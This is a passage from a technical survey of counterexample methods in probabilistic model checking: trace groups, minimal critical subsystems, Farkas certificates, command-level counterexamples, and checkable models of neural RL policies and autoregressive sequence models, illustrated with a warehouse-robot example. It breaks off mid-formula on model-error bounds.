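Andrés, D'Argenio and van Rossum (2008), in *Significant Diagnostic Counterexamples in Probabilistic Model Checking*, keep the traces but sort them into groups, which they call witnesses. They object that plain sets of traces are very large and often infinite, that many of the traces have tiny probabilities, and that many are so alike that reading a second one teaches the engineer nothing. Their most serious objection is that the most probable traces may point to the wrong part of the system.

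They illustrate this with a chain that goes left with probability 0.4 and right with probability 0.6. Both sides contain a loop that eventually ends in failure, but each pass through the loop fails with probability 0.5 on the left and only 0.01 on the right. The failure probability is allowed to be at most 0.5. The six most probable traces all go left, with probabilities from 0.2 down to 0.00625, while the most probable trace on the right has probability 0.006. The smallest counterexample, found by the method of the previous section, has 26 traces, and the six on the left account for 78% of its probability. Yet repairing the left side would not bring the chain within the bound, because the right side alone contributes a failure probability of 0.6.

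Andrés and colleagues want a grouping to have five properties:

- Similarity: the traces in a group should give similar debugging information.
- Accuracy: groups with a higher probability should show behaviour that is more likely to contain errors.
- Originality: different groups should give different information.
- Significance: the probability of a group should be close to the bound.
- Finiteness: there should be finitely many groups.

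Their construction treats two traces as similar if they differ only in what they do inside loops. It first stops all runs that have failed or can no longer fail. Then it looks for strongly connected components, which are the largest sets of states in which every state can reach every other. It replaces each component by its entry states and gives each entry state a direct transition to every exit, with the probability that a run entering there will leave by that exit. (By their formal definition, only components with at least two states count, but their first example also merges a single state with a loop to itself. The robot's junction is such a state, and the rest of this section treats it in the same way.)

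The new chain has no loops, so it has finitely many paths to failure. Andrés and colleagues call each of these paths a rail, and the set of original traces that follow it a torrent. They prove that every rail has the same probability as its torrent and that no trace belongs to two torrents. The ordinary shortest-path search then finds the smallest set of torrents whose total probability exceeds the bound.

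For the robot, the new chain leads from the junction straight to the crash with probability 0.2, which leaves two paths to failure:

| Group | Mass | Most probable trace in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Start, junction, crash | 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Start, aisle, crash | 0.5 · 0.08 = 0.04 | 0.04 |

Grouping the traces reverses the ranking. The aisle crash ranked first among single traces by a factor of four, but the junction ranks first among groups, and its traces are enough to prove the violation of the 5% bound without the aisle crash. An engineer who saw this table would look at the junction before ordering a new sensor.

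In the leader election with four computers and two identities, the same construction puts all the failed rounds into one component with eight exits, one for each successful pick. This gives eight groups with a mass of 0.125 each, and all eight are needed to exceed 0.99. Eight groups are far better than 1.8 million traces, although the number of groups still grows quickly with the number of computers.

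Andrés and colleagues show the engineer the most probable trace of each group, because a rail isn't a run of the original system. For the junction, that trace is a crash on the first step of waiting. But more than half of the junction crashes happen on the seventh step or later, and the trace doesn't show a long wait. The regular expression is more helpful here because its star shows that the robot can go round the loop many times.

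The construction guarantees only one of the five properties, finiteness. Andrés and colleagues argue for the others with examples and report no experiment on whether engineers find faults faster with groups than with single traces. Accuracy is an especially strong assumption. If 30% of the robots that entered the aisle crashed, the aisle's group would have a mass of 0.15 and would come first, even though no change to the policy could prevent those crashes.

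### Which traces count as similar

The ranking of groups, like that of single traces, depends on how detailed the model is. Suppose the warehouse model records whether the robot hits a forklift, a cart or a shelf at the junction, and the three are equally likely. The robot behaves as before, but the model now has three crash states for the junction. The construction therefore returns three junction groups with a mass of about 0.033 each, and the aisle group, at 0.04, ranks first again.

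Merging equivalent states first, as Han and colleagues do, would restore the junction group if all the crash states had the same label. If the labels distinguish the obstacles, the states are not equivalent and stay separate. So the modeller decides the ranking when she chooses the labels, perhaps long before anyone asks for an explanation. Neither choice is wrong, because an engineer deciding whether to change the waiting rule needs all the junction crashes in one group, while one choosing a sensor for forklifts needs them separated.

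Groups can also be too large. Andrés and colleagues discuss a system that is almost entirely one strongly connected component, for which their method returns a single group with probability 1. They argue that this is still more informative than a list of similar traces, because it suggests that the designer forgot a way out of the component. An engineer who needs more detail can look up the probability of reaching each of the component's exits from each state inside it.

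That defence is less convincing when the component contains several unrelated faults. Suppose that, after a safe trip, the robot returns to the start with probability 0.01 and otherwise stops for good. Its failure probability barely changes, from 0.14 to 0.141. But the start, the aisle and the junction can now all reach one another, so they form one component, and every crash falls into the same group. The most probable trace in that group is the aisle crash, so the engineer would see that crash labelled with a probability of 0.141, although about 70% of that probability comes from the junction.

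## Finding the smallest part of a model that already violates the bound

Instead of listing or grouping traces, an engineer can look for a small part of the model that violates the bound by itself, much as Chadha and Viswanathan do. The robot's start, junction and crash states are enough, because they give a crash probability of 0.10, above the bound of 0.05. No other three states exceed the bound. The same three states are also enough for the robot that sometimes returns to the start, where the grouping method could not separate the crashes.

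### States instead of traces

Ábrahám and colleagues define a subsystem of a Markov chain as a subset of its states that includes the initial state. Transitions between selected states keep their original probabilities. Transitions to any other state are removed, and the runs that would have taken them count as harmless. The failure probability of a subsystem is therefore at most that of the full chain.

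A subsystem is critical if it reaches the failure region with probability above the bound. A minimal critical subsystem has the fewest states of all critical subsystems, and a smallest critical subsystem is a minimal one with the greatest failure probability. For the robot and the bound of 0.05, the smallest critical subsystem consists of the start, the junction and the crash state.

Every critical subsystem represents a counterexample set, which consists of all the failure traces that stay inside the subsystem. Here the set contains the infinitely many traces that crash at the junction. Three states are enough to describe them all because the loop at the junction is a single transition in the model, however often a run takes it. Proving a violation of the bound 0.1399 takes either 67 individual traces or a subsystem of four states.

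| Bound | Minimal critical subsystems | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.04 | Start, junction, crash | 0.10 |
| | Start, aisle, crash | 0.04 |
| From 0.04 to just below 0.10 | Start, junction, crash | 0.10 |
| From 0.10 to just below 0.14 | Start, aisle, junction, crash | 0.14 |

If the bound is close to the true failure probability, the smallest violating subsystem contains every state that matters, and the engineer learns nothing about where to look. In the leader election with four computers and two identities, a subsystem needs all 16 possible picks to exceed 0.99, since leaving out even one lowers the probability of electing a leader to 8/9 or less. The subsystem is then the whole model, though it is still far shorter than a list of 1.8 million traces.

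With a low bound, there may be several minimal subsystems. If the bound is 0.03, the junction and the aisle each violate it alone. The junction is the "smallest" under the definition because its probability of 0.10 is higher than the aisle's 0.04. An engineer who saw only that result might retrain the robot to cross immediately, but its failure probability would then be 0.045, still above the bound.

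Knowing both critical subsystems helps in choosing a repair. A change outside a critical subsystem doesn't affect the probability of the traces inside it, so a successful repair has to change something in every critical subsystem. At a bound of 0.05, this rules out repairing only the sensor, because the junction subsystem doesn't contain the aisle. At 0.03, the aisle subsystem contains no state in which the robot's choice makes a difference, so no policy can meet the bound.

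### An optimisation problem with yes-or-no variables

Ábrahám and colleagues find a smallest critical subsystem with a mixed integer linear program. This is an optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear and some of the variables must be whole numbers. Each state s has two variables. The variable xₛ is 1 if the subsystem includes s and 0 if it does not, and pₛ is a number between 0 and 1 that stands for the probability of failure from s inside the subsystem. The program minimises

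Σ xₛ − ½ · p_start,

where the sum runs over all states, under four constraints:

- pₛ = xₛ for every failure state s. A failure state in the subsystem has failure probability 1, and one outside it contributes nothing.
- pₛ ≤ xₛ for every other state. If the subsystem leaves out s, this forces pₛ to 0.
- pₛ ≤ Σ P(s,s′) · pₛ′ for every other state. The value of s can't exceed the average value of its next states, weighted by their probabilities.
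- p_start must be greater than the bound, which makes the subsystem critical.

The sum in the objective counts the selected states, so each extra state adds 1. The other term lowers the objective as the failure probability rises, but by at most 1/2, because a probability is at most 1. This term can therefore break ties between subsystems of equal size, but it can never make a larger subsystem score better than a smaller one.

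The third constraint is an inequality because a state outside the subsystem must have the value 0 even if its successors have higher values. As with the equations for the failure probability, the engineer must first delete all states that cannot reach the failure region. Otherwise the robot's "safe" state, which leads only to itself, would give the constraint p ≤ p. Every value satisfies this constraint, so the solver could set the state's failure probability to 1.

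For the robot and the bound of 0.05, the solution is:

| State | x | p |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.10 |
| Aisle | 0 | 0 |
| Junction | 1 | 0.2 |
| Crash | 1 | 1 |

The objective is 3 − 0.05 = 2.95. Including the aisle would raise p_start to 0.14 but worsen the objective to 4 − 0.07 = 3.93.

In a decision process, the program also has to choose the policy, because the policy with the highest failure probability may not have the smallest critical subsystem. Ábrahám and colleagues therefore add a yes-or-no variable for each action in each state and require exactly one action per selected state. In their example with the bound of 0.75, the two most probable failing runs need incompatible actions. The program fixes one action at the start and returns three states with a failure probability of 5/6.

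Loops cause a new problem when the program must also choose the policy. If the robot could park at the junction forever, the constraint for that action would again be p ≤ p, and the solver could set p to 1 even though the robot never moves. The program needs more variables to exclude such solutions. A trained policy already fixes the actions, so the simpler program for Markov chains is enough.

### Why the search is hard

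A greedy search easily finds the smallest set of traces because each trace's probability doesn't depend on the other traces in the set. This doesn't work for states, because what a state contributes depends on which other states are in the subsystem. The junction adds nothing without the crash state, just as the crash state adds nothing without a way to reach it.

Chadha and Viswanathan proved hardness for decision processes, but the difficulty of the problem for Markov chains remained open for some years. Funke, Jantsch and Baier (2019) proved in *Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints* that the problem is NP-complete even for chains without loops. Fixing the policy therefore simplifies the program but doesn't make the problem easy in general.

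The proof starts from the clique problem, which asks whether a network contains k points that are all connected to one another. It uses a chain with one state for each point and one for each connection. A run moves from the start to a point and then to one of that point's connections. Including a connection helps a subsystem most when both its end points are also included, because runs can then reach the connection through either one. With a suitable threshold, a small enough subsystem exists only if the network has k points that are all connected to one another.

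The problem is easy if the chain is a tree, so that each state can be reached in only one way. An algorithm can then work upwards from the leaves and record, for each state and each size, the highest failure probability that a subsystem of that size can have. The induced chains of learned policies are rarely trees, since an agent can usually reach the same state by several routes.

### A list of numbers as proof

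A subsystem shows where the danger is, but confirming that it is critical requires computing its failure probability, which can be as hard as the original calculation. Funke and colleagues therefore look for proofs that anyone can check with simple arithmetic. They call these proofs Farkas certificates, after Farkas' lemma, a classical result about linear inequalities.

For a Markov chain, such a certificate can be a list with one number for each state. The crash state has the value 1 and the safe state 0. Every other value must be at most the weighted average of the values of the next states, and the value of the start must exceed the bound. The p column in the robot's solution is a certificate of this kind:

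- Start: 0.10 ≤ 0.5 · 0 + 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.10
- Aisle: 0 ≤ 0.08 · 1 + 0.92 · 0 = 0.08
- Junction: 0.2 ≤ 0.02 · 1 + 0.90 · 0.2 + 0.08 · 0 = 0.2

These three lines prove that the robot crashes with probability at least 0.10, even if the software that produced the numbers has a bug. Suppose some of the values were higher than the true failure probabilities, and take a state where the excess is greatest. The inequality can hold there only if all its next states have the same excess, and so must all of their next states, and so on. But a run from any state can reach a crash or safe state, and the values of those states are exact, so no value can be too high.

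The aisle's value is zero, so the proof holds without it. Funke and colleagues show that, in general, the states with positive values in a certificate form a critical subsystem, and every critical subsystem contains the positive states of some certificate. The more zeros a certificate has, the smaller its subsystem, so finding a minimal subsystem is the same as finding a certificate with the most zeros.

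A certificate can also prove the opposite, that a model meets the bound. If each state's value is at least the weighted average of the values of the next states, the start's value is an upper limit on the failure probability. For the robot that crosses at once, the values 0.045 for the start, 0.08 for the aisle and 0.01 for the junction prove that it meets the bound of 0.05.

Without the yes-or-no variables, the problem becomes an ordinary linear program, which solvers can handle at much larger sizes. Funke and colleagues use this in a heuristic that first finds the certificate whose entries have the smallest sum. It then weights each entry by one divided by its current value (or by an even larger number if the value is zero) and minimizes the weighted sum. Small entries now have large weights, so the second solution tends to set them to zero. In the experiment that varied the number of rounds,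 the second round made the subsystem noticeably smaller, but further rounds made little difference.

Each run had four processor cores and a limit of 30 minutes. The exact program timed out on almost all the Markov chains. Among the decision processes, it finished only for one type of query on a model with 528 states. The heuristics took less than five minutes on every decision process, including one with 36,850 states. In most of these cases, they found subsystems at least as small as the best the exact program found before timing out.

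*Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz, 2024) extends the certificates to combinations of requirements, such as limits on several kinds of failure at once. Funke and colleagues had to assume that every run eventually ends in one of two final states. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (2025) drops such restrictions and gives certificates for all finite decision processes, along with a checker proved correct in Isabelle.

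### Growing a subsystem from paths

Older heuristics build the subsystem one path at a time. They start with only the start state, add the states on a probable path to failure, compute the failure probability of the result, and continue until it exceeds the bound. Ábrahám and colleagues describe three ways of choosing the next path:

- Global search takes the next most probable path from the start to a failure.
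- Local search takes the most probable path that leaves the current subsystem and comes back to it.
- Extended best-first search explores the model from the start, always continuing from the state that looks most promising, and adds explored states once they connect to a failure. It doesn't need the whole model in memory.

On a nine-state chain with a bound of 0.4, global search returns a six-state subsystem with a failure probability of 13/24. Local search finds a minimal subsystem of four states, with a failure probability of 5/12.

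Global and local search both start with the most probable trace, which can be a poor starting point. For the robot, that trace is the aisle crash. Its probability of 0.04 is too low to violate the bound, so both searches add the junction. The result has all four states and a failure probability of 0.14. The aisle is no longer necessary, but neither search removes it. A final pass that tries to delete each state in turn would find the junction subsystem. With a bound of 0.03, the searches would stop after the aisle crash, and deleting states could not help because the aisle subsystem is already minimal.

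Two public tools implement these searches. DiPro offers extended best-first search and the K* algorithm for single traces. COMICS offers global and local search. It can also start with a simplified model that reduces each strongly connected component to its entries and exits, and an engineer can then expand only the components that interest her. This would help with the returning robot, whose start, aisle and junction all lie in one component.

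In 2014, Ábrahám and colleagues reported that COMICS was faster and found smaller subsystems than DiPro on models with up to a million states, but that DiPro could be the better choice for larger models. A third program, LTLSubsys, computes a minimal subsystem but was almost always slower. Its solver often found the minimal subsystem within seconds, then took a long time to prove that nothing smaller existed. In some cases, local search found a subsystem within about 10% of the minimum size in much less time. Versions of the searches that store sets of states as compact diagrams could handle billions of states.

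In Funke and colleagues' tests, the running time of COMICS grew with the bound, while their own heuristic's did not. On a file-transfer protocol with 15,875 states, its local search stopped with an error for bounds of 0.000021 and above, and its global search ran out of memory at 0.000026.

Storm is the safest choice for an engineer who needs a maintained tool. It has been open source since 2017, and the 2025 work on fixed-point certificates added new functions to it. Volk, Heck and colleagues published an introduction to it in 2026. It is unclear whether anyone still maintains DiPro or COMICS. *SWITSS* (2020), which introduces a tool of the same name for computing subsystems from Farkas certificates, reports that LTLSubsys was not publicly available.

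### The fewest commands that break the bound

The number of states in a subsystem depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. Suppose the robot's network takes as input the number of steps the robot has waited. The junction then splits into a series of states, one for each number of steps, with a final state for all longer waits. The robot behaves as before, but the smallest critical subsystem for the bound of 0.05 now has five states: the start, the aisle, the first two junction states and the crash. Its failure probability is 0.059. A subsystem without the aisle would need seven junction states to violate the bound. Before the split, the aisle could be left out because a single junction state with a loop covered waits of any length.

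Engineers usually write a short program from which the model checker generates such states, rather than listing them one by one. In the language of PRISM, a widely used model checker, the program consists of commands, each with a condition and a list of possible updates with their probabilities. The robot's program needs three commands, which correspond to the rows of its transition table for the start, the aisle and waiting at the junction.

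*High-Level Counterexamples for Probabilistic Automata* (Wimmer, Jansen and colleagues, 2015) presents a method for finding the smallest set of commands that violates the requirement on its own. For the robot and the bound of 0.05, this set contains the commands for the start and for waiting at the junction. The set stays the same if the states record the waiting time, because one command still covers every step of waiting. Any successful repair has to change at least one of these commands.

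The optimisation problem is similar to the one for states, but the objective counts commands. It is also NP-complete. A transition can contribute to the failure probability only if the selection includes all the commands that generate it. There are usually far fewer commands than states, but the optimisation problem still needs variables for the states to compute the failure probability.

One case study by Wimmer and colleagues is a protocol in which two processes agree on an outcome by repeatedly flipping coins. A shared counter goes down when a coin shows 0 and up when it shows 1, and the protocol ends when the counter crosses a limit. With fair coins, the probability that both processes finish with 0 is at most 0.5556. Wimmer and colleagues introduced a fault by making the coins show 0 with probability 0.8, which raised that maximum to 0.9999. For a bound of 0.5, the smallest set of commands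 that violates the bound did not include the one that raises the counter. They take this as a hint that the coin flip is faulty.

The coin-flipping command starts every round, so its presence in the set is not very informative. The clue is the absence of the command for the other outcome, but an engineer has to know the protocol well to interpret it.

Wimmer and colleagues also measured the method on standard models, with a limit of ten minutes for each run:

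| Model | States | States in the subsystem | Commands | Commands in the result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wireless network, one collision | 96,419 | 7 | 78 | 8 | 2 s |
| FireWire leader election | 1,743 | 412 | 68 | 28 | 29 s |
| Ethernet-type network | 7,958 | 1,769* | 38 | 36 | 77 s |
| Fair-coin protocol | 272 | 25* | 14 | 9* | over 600 s |

An asterisk marks the best result found within the limit, though that result may not be minimal. The times are for the fastest combination of extra constraints that Wimmer and colleagues tried. For the wireless network, the method reduces 78 commands to eight in two seconds. For the Ethernet-type network, it returns 36 of 38 commands, which hardly narrows the search for a fault.

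After selecting the commands, Wimmer and colleagues simplify them by removing updates that are not needed for the violation. Storm also computes command-level counterexamples. Hensel and colleagues explain that Storm searches candidate parts of the program and returns the smallest one that violates the requirement.

### What the method can name in a neural policy

The commands in a learned agent's program describe the environment, not the neural network, which only determines which commands apply in each state. The method can return "waiting at the junction" for the robot only because the modeller wrote a separate command for waiting there. If one command covered waiting everywhere in the warehouse, the method would return "waiting", and the engineer would not know where waiting was dangerous.

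Wimmer and colleagues' method attaches one or more labels to each transition and finds the smallest set of labels whose transitions are enough to violate the bound. Labels can represent commands, states, modules or the values of a variable. Wimmer and colleagues do not consider learned policies. *Minimal witnesses for probabilistic timed automata* (2020) applies a similar idea to models with clocks. It measures the size of a part by how many locations from the model's description it contains, regardless of how many clock readings each location has.

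For a learned policy, an engineer could use the chosen action as a label, or the action and a region of the warehouse. If the robot's states recorded the waiting time, all the junction states could share the label "waits at the junction", and the smallest set would again leave out the aisle. For a policy like Gross's platelet policy, with 31 order sizes, the method could look for the fewest order sizes that together break a bound. The explanation would describe the policy's behavior in terms the engineer chose beforehand. If the network's mistakes depend on a combination of inputs that no label describes, the result will be vague or contain most of the labels.

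The method cannot identify which parts of the network are responsible. Removing a label only deletes transitions, so it can lower the failure probability but never raise it, and the proof depends on this. After a neuron is removed, the network still chooses an action in every state, but it may choose different actions, which could be safer or more dangerous. The remaining neurons would therefore define a new policy, and its violations would not prove anything about the original one.

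An engineer could instead approximate the network with a list of readable rules and treat each rule as a command. The smallest critical set would then consist of rules such as "if the junction is busy, wait". However, this set would prove only that the rules violate the bound. To prove that the network does too, the engineer would have to check that it chooses the same actions as the rules in every state of the critical subsystem.

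## Building a model of a learned policy that can be checked

The robot's Markov chain fits in a small table, so any of the methods described so far can search it. A neural policy doesn't come with such a table. An engineer has the network, which returns an action for each state, and either a written model of the environment or only some recordings. She has to build a chain, or something close to one, before she can look for a counterexample set, and how she builds it determines whether the failures she finds are real.

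### Visiting every state the policy can reach

The most direct way to build the model is to query the network in every state the policy can reach. COOL-MC, a tool that Gross and three colleagues presented in 2022, does this but skips states that can't affect the requirement. It uses only the network's outputs, so it works for any number of layers and neurons. The resulting chain is exact relative to the written model of the environment, so both "violated" and "satisfied" are reliable verdicts about that model.

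For the platelet policy, the chain for the stockout requirement is much smaller than the full decision process. It has 5,209 states and 41,987 transitions, while Gross counts 1,684,220 states and about 20 million transitions in the full process. A separate chain for the opposite problem, a completely full store, has 5,115 states and gives a probability of 0.0105 that the store fills up within 200 steps.

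Much of this saving depends on the policy being deterministic. Gross and Spieker built chains for three games twice, once with the network's likeliest action in each state and once with every action that has a positive probability:

| Game | States, likeliest action | States, sampled actions | States in the full model | Time, likeliest action | Time, sampled actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 123 | 496 | 496 | 2.5 s | 11 s |
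| Crazy Climber | 8,192 | 40,960 | 40,960 | 146 s | 1,313 s |
| Avoiding two obstacles | 625 | 15,625 | 15,625 | 1.5 s | 1,325 s |

With sampled actions, the chain contained every state of the full model in all three games, because a network that gives each action some probability, however small, can reach almost any state. The obstacle game's chain had 892,165 transitions, the most in the experiment. Checking the finished chains took a negligible part of the time. Building and checking the full *Crazy Climber* model without the network took 0.4 seconds, so the 22 minutes for the sampled policy presumably went into querying the network.

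Once the chain exists, the engineer can extract a counterexample set, trace groups or a critical subsystem from it. *COOL-MC* mostly outputs verdicts and probabilities. *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)* (2023) instead uses subsystems, defining a counterexample as a minimal sub-model that contains the violating behaviour.

A formula can also define a trace group and give its probability mass without listing the traces. Gross found a probability of 0.015 that the platelet stock stays at five units or more until it runs out, which is about half of the total stockout probability of 0.029. So in roughly half of all stockouts, one day's demand uses up a stock of at least five units, and a manager would get no warning from a low stock level the day before.

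Such formulas can refer to the policy as well as the stock. Gross labels each state with the action the network chooses there and the input that matters most to that choice, using a method from Gross and Spieker's 2025 paper *PCTL Model Checking for Temporal RL Policy Safety Explanations*. To find that input, the method shuffles the values of one input at a time across states and records how often the action changes. An engineer can then ask how likely the policy is to reach a Friday on which the day of the week is not the most important input. The answer is again a probability, but the same labels could be used to group failure traces.

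### Merging states and checking for false alarms

When there are too many reachable states to visit, one option is to merge them. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) describes states by predicates, which are yes-or-no conditions such as x + y ≤ 1, and merges states that satisfy the same predicates into one abstract state. The abstraction contains a transition if at least one of the merged states has it under the policy. A constraint solver has to find such a state using a formula that includes the policy's neural network, so the method becomes harder as the network grows.

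An abstract state can inherit several probability distributions from the states inside it, and the method uses the worst one. The abstract failure probability is therefore at least as high as the real one, so if the abstract probability meets the bound, the policy does too.

If the abstraction's crash probability exceeds the bound, the policy may still be safe. Suppose the robot's requirement allowed a crash probability of up to 0.15, which the waiting robot, at 0.14, would satisfy. An abstraction that merges the aisle with the junction allows either row of the table in the merged state. The worst choice is to wait every time, which gives a crash probability of 0.2. Half of this probability comes from runs that enter the aisle and then crash while waiting at the junction, which is impossible in the real system. A counterexample that exists in the abstraction but not in the real system is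 called spurious. Adding a predicate that separates the merged states, here "the robot is in the aisle", removes it. The abstraction then gives 0.14, and the method returns "safe".

Vinzent and colleagues repeat this cycle of checking and refining until they reach a verdict. Their abstract counterexample is a set of paths, which they collect in order of decreasing probability with the search of Han and colleagues until the mass exceeds the bound. Such a set can be spurious for four reasons:

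- The environment may rule out one of the paths under any policy, as in the robot example.
- The environment may allow a path, but the network would choose a different action somewhere along it.
- Each path may be possible, but no single start state may allow enough of them. If the robot could start at one of two docks, one leading only to the aisle and the other only to the junction, adding up both kinds of crash would overstate the risk from either dock.
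- Enough paths may share a start state in the environment, but not once the network chooses the actions.

Each finding leads to new predicates. The check for the last problem tests one large subset of the paths. If that subset fails, the check treats the whole set as spurious, although another subset might have proved the violation. This adds rounds but cannot produce a wrong verdict. Vinzent and colleagues prove that the procedure always ends and that both verdicts, "safe" and "unsafe", are correct.

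An "unsafe" verdict thus rests on a set of traces. Each abstract path records which random outcome occurred at every step, so the path and a start state together determine one concrete run. The solver has confirmed that the network produces all of these runs from the same start state. Of the four approaches, only this one checks a set of traces against the network and returns it as the proof.

This kind of checking is hard to scale. Vinzent and colleagues tested 32 combinations of task and policy, with tasks such as stacking blocks that sometimes slip and driving a truck that sometimes drops packages. The networks had two hidden layers of at most 64 neurons each. The program narrowed down an interval for the failure probability rather than testing a single bound, and each run was limited to 12 hours and 4 GB of memory. It finished in 16 cases. In ten of these, the policy's failure probability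 was at least 0.95, and in the other six the interval was at most 0.04 wide. In ten of the unfinished cases, the interval still ran from 0.1 to 1.

These results look better for a requirement like the robot's. All 32 lower limits were at least 0.1, so every policy breaks a 5% bound from its worst start state. Finding out how often a policy fails was harder than proving that it fails too often. The path sets also exceeded 10,000 paths in eight cases, and six of those runs hit the time or memory limit. Vinzent and colleagues suggest describing the path sets more compactly, for example with regular expressions, but haven't tried this yet.

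They also translated the networks into the input languages of five general model checkers, including Storm and PRISM. Storm finished one case, in 180 seconds compared with less than 80 for the new method, and the other four finished none. COOL-MC, which keeps the network outside the model, was not among the five, so this comparison is not evidence against it.

### Fitting a graph to recorded runs

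Both approaches need a written model of the environment. *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration* (Le, Shefin and colleagues, 2025) instead builds a model from a fixed set of recorded interactions. It clusters similar states and draws an edge between two clusters wherever the recordings contain a transition between them. The probability of an edge is its observed frequency. Each cluster gets a readable description such as "near the start". Storm then checks whether the policy reaches its goal safely with the required probability.

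If Storm finds a violation, Le and colleagues "conclude with certainty that the policy is unsafe", though this doesn't follow from their construction. They don't conclude that the policy is safe if Storm finds none, because the recordings may have missed something.

The model can overstate the risk of a violation because of how it labels clusters unsafe. A second neural network estimates the future safety cost from each state, and a cluster is unsafe if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Suppose this network correctly estimated the robot's crash risk as 0.08 in the aisle and 0.2 at the junction. With a threshold of 0.15, the junction would count as unsafe. The graph would give a probability of 0.54 for reaching an unsafe state (0.5 for entering the junction and 0.04 for crashing in the aisle), and Storm would report that the robot breaks a limit of 20%. The real robot crashes with probability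 0.14, which is within that limit.

The clusters also cause false alarms, for the same reason as the merged aisle and junction above. A run through the graph can enter a cluster at one state and leave from another that the policy could never have reached from the first. Le and colleagues assume that their graph covers everything the policy can reach. Under that assumption, a "safe" verdict can be trusted, but an "unsafe" verdict needs checking because the graph may also include runs the policy can't produce. Vinzent and colleagues make this check for every path. Le and colleagues describe no such check, and their procedure stops once Storm reports a violation.

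Le and colleagues' own measurements give reason for doubt. They compared each cluster's action with the policy's actual action, and the two agreed in over 83% of clusters in a navigation task, 51% in a maze, and 37% in a simulated insulin-dosing task, the most complex of the three. Storm found 5 to 11 violations per task. When they replaced their clustering method with the simpler k-means, Storm found two violations in the navigation task and none in the others. The policies were the same, so the number of violations depended on the clustering. They take this as evidence that k-means misses violations, which is plausible because k-means agreed less with the policy. But without replaying the violations, nobody can tell how many of the 5 to 11 were real.

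The counterexample in this method is a single path through the clusters. In the navigation task, for example, the path runs from the start to the edge of a risk area and then into the area. Le and colleagues do not require the path's own probability to exceed the allowed failure probability, so even if every edge were accurate, the path would generally show how the policy can fail without proving that it fails too often. An engineer can still use the path as a starting point by running the real policy many times and counting how often it fails in this way, which replaces the claimed certainty with a statistical estimate.

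### Unrolling a sequence model

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the tokens so far. This kind of model, called autoregressive, already defines a Markov chain if the state is the entire text so far. The chain never returns to an earlier state because the text only gets longer.

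The difficulty is its size, since every token multiplies the number of possible texts. Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, therefore cut branches. They drop tokens with a probability below 0.5%, texts whose total probability falls below 0.0001, and everything after 20 steps. (An earlier method, in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025), also builds a restricted chain from a language model's outputs.) The dropped probability goes into separate end states and is not redistributed, so the branches that remain keep their original probabilities. For a failure that shows only in the finished text, this gives

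failure mass in the chain ≤ true failure probability ≤ failure mass in the chain + dropped mass.

The model can produce every failure trace in this chain with exactly the stated probability, so no counterexample is spurious. A set of failure traces whose total probability exceeds the bound therefore proves the violation. Spieker and colleagues warn that finding no failures in the chain doesn't prove that the model has none. It does, however, limit the probability of failure to at most the dropped probability mass.

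The main test used a small model that plans how to manufacture a part and must put operations that shape the part before those that finish it. When the model was trained on 70% of the data, its chains contained no misordered plans and the average dropped mass was 0.026, so misordered plans have an average probability of at most 0.026. When it was trained on 1% of the data, the average dropped mass was 0.863, which is too high to be a useful upper limit. Over 50 inputs, five rounds of restoring the most important dropped branches only reduced the median dropped mass from 0.929 to 0.919, because the probability was spread over too many unlikely continuations.

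To explain a violation, Spieker and colleagues return the most probable failing sequence, which they find with Dijkstra's algorithm. For the model trained on 1% of the data, they chose the input with the highest probability of a misordered plan. The most probable misordered plan for that input began with grinding, a finishing operation, and had a probability of 0.0035. This is a real defect that a test would miss if it always chose the most probable token. But this plan alone would not prove that the total probability of misordered plans exceeds 5%. Since no other failing sequence is more probable, a counterexample set for that bound would need at least 15 sequences.

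The largest chains came from a model with 87 million parameters that writes molecules as text. They had up to 37,397 states and took about eight minutes each to build on average. Among the 90 prompts that led to at least one valid molecule, the average probability was 0.248 for finished texts and 0.084 for valid molecules, which leaves 0.164 for invalid ones, well above a bound of 5%. A single sequence is a poor explanation for a failure this common, because we can't tell from it whether the invalid molecules share one mistake or have dozens of different ones. The chains are finite and have no loops, so it would be straightforward to continue searching for the next most probable sequences.

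### How model error undermines a proof

All these guarantees, except the one for sequence models, are relative to a model of the environment, and small errors in that model add up over a long run. The error is usually measured by total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions. If the model's waiting row at the junction gives 0.02 for a crash and 0.08 for safety, but the true values are 0.019 and 0.081, the total variation is 0.001.

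Suppose no row of the model is off by more than ε. If we run the model and the real system side by side, matching their random outcomes as often as possible, they diverge with probability at most ε at each step, and so with probability at most Hε over H steps. If they never diverge, either both fail or neither does, so the model's probability of failing within H steps is wrong by at most Hε. With ε = 0.001 and H = 50, this bound is 0.05, which equals the robot's entire limit.

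The actual error is often much smaller. Correcting the waiting row changes the robot's failure probability from 0.14 to 0.135. The change is only 0.005 because the other rows are correct and the robot waits an average of five steps per run (half of the runs reach the junction, where the robot waits ten steps on average).

The same limit applies to the mass of any set of traces with at most H steps. A counterexample set therefore still proves a violation if its mass exceeds the bound by more than Hε. This is bad news for the smallest counterexample, because the search stops as soon as the mass is above the bound. The robot's three traces have a mass of 0.059 and at most three steps, so the proof tolerates an error of just under 0.003 per step. Adding traces raises the mass but also the number of steps:

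| Traces in the set | Mass | Longest trace | Error tolerated per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0590 | 3 steps | 0.0030 |
| 4 | 0.0671 | 4 steps | 0.0043 |
| 8 | 0.0922 | 8 steps | 0.0053 |
| 23 | 0.1302 | 23 steps | 0.0035 |

The most robust proof has eight traces. An engineer who doesn't fully trust her model should therefore ask for more traces than the minimum.

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, use a limit of this kind for agents that learn while a safety mechanism overrides risky actions. To keep the total error over H steps below ε′, they require an error of at most ε′/H in every row. They also calculate how much data is enough to learn the rows this accurately. The number of visits to each combination of state and action is of the order of

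(H/ε′)² · |S| · log(|A||S|/δ),

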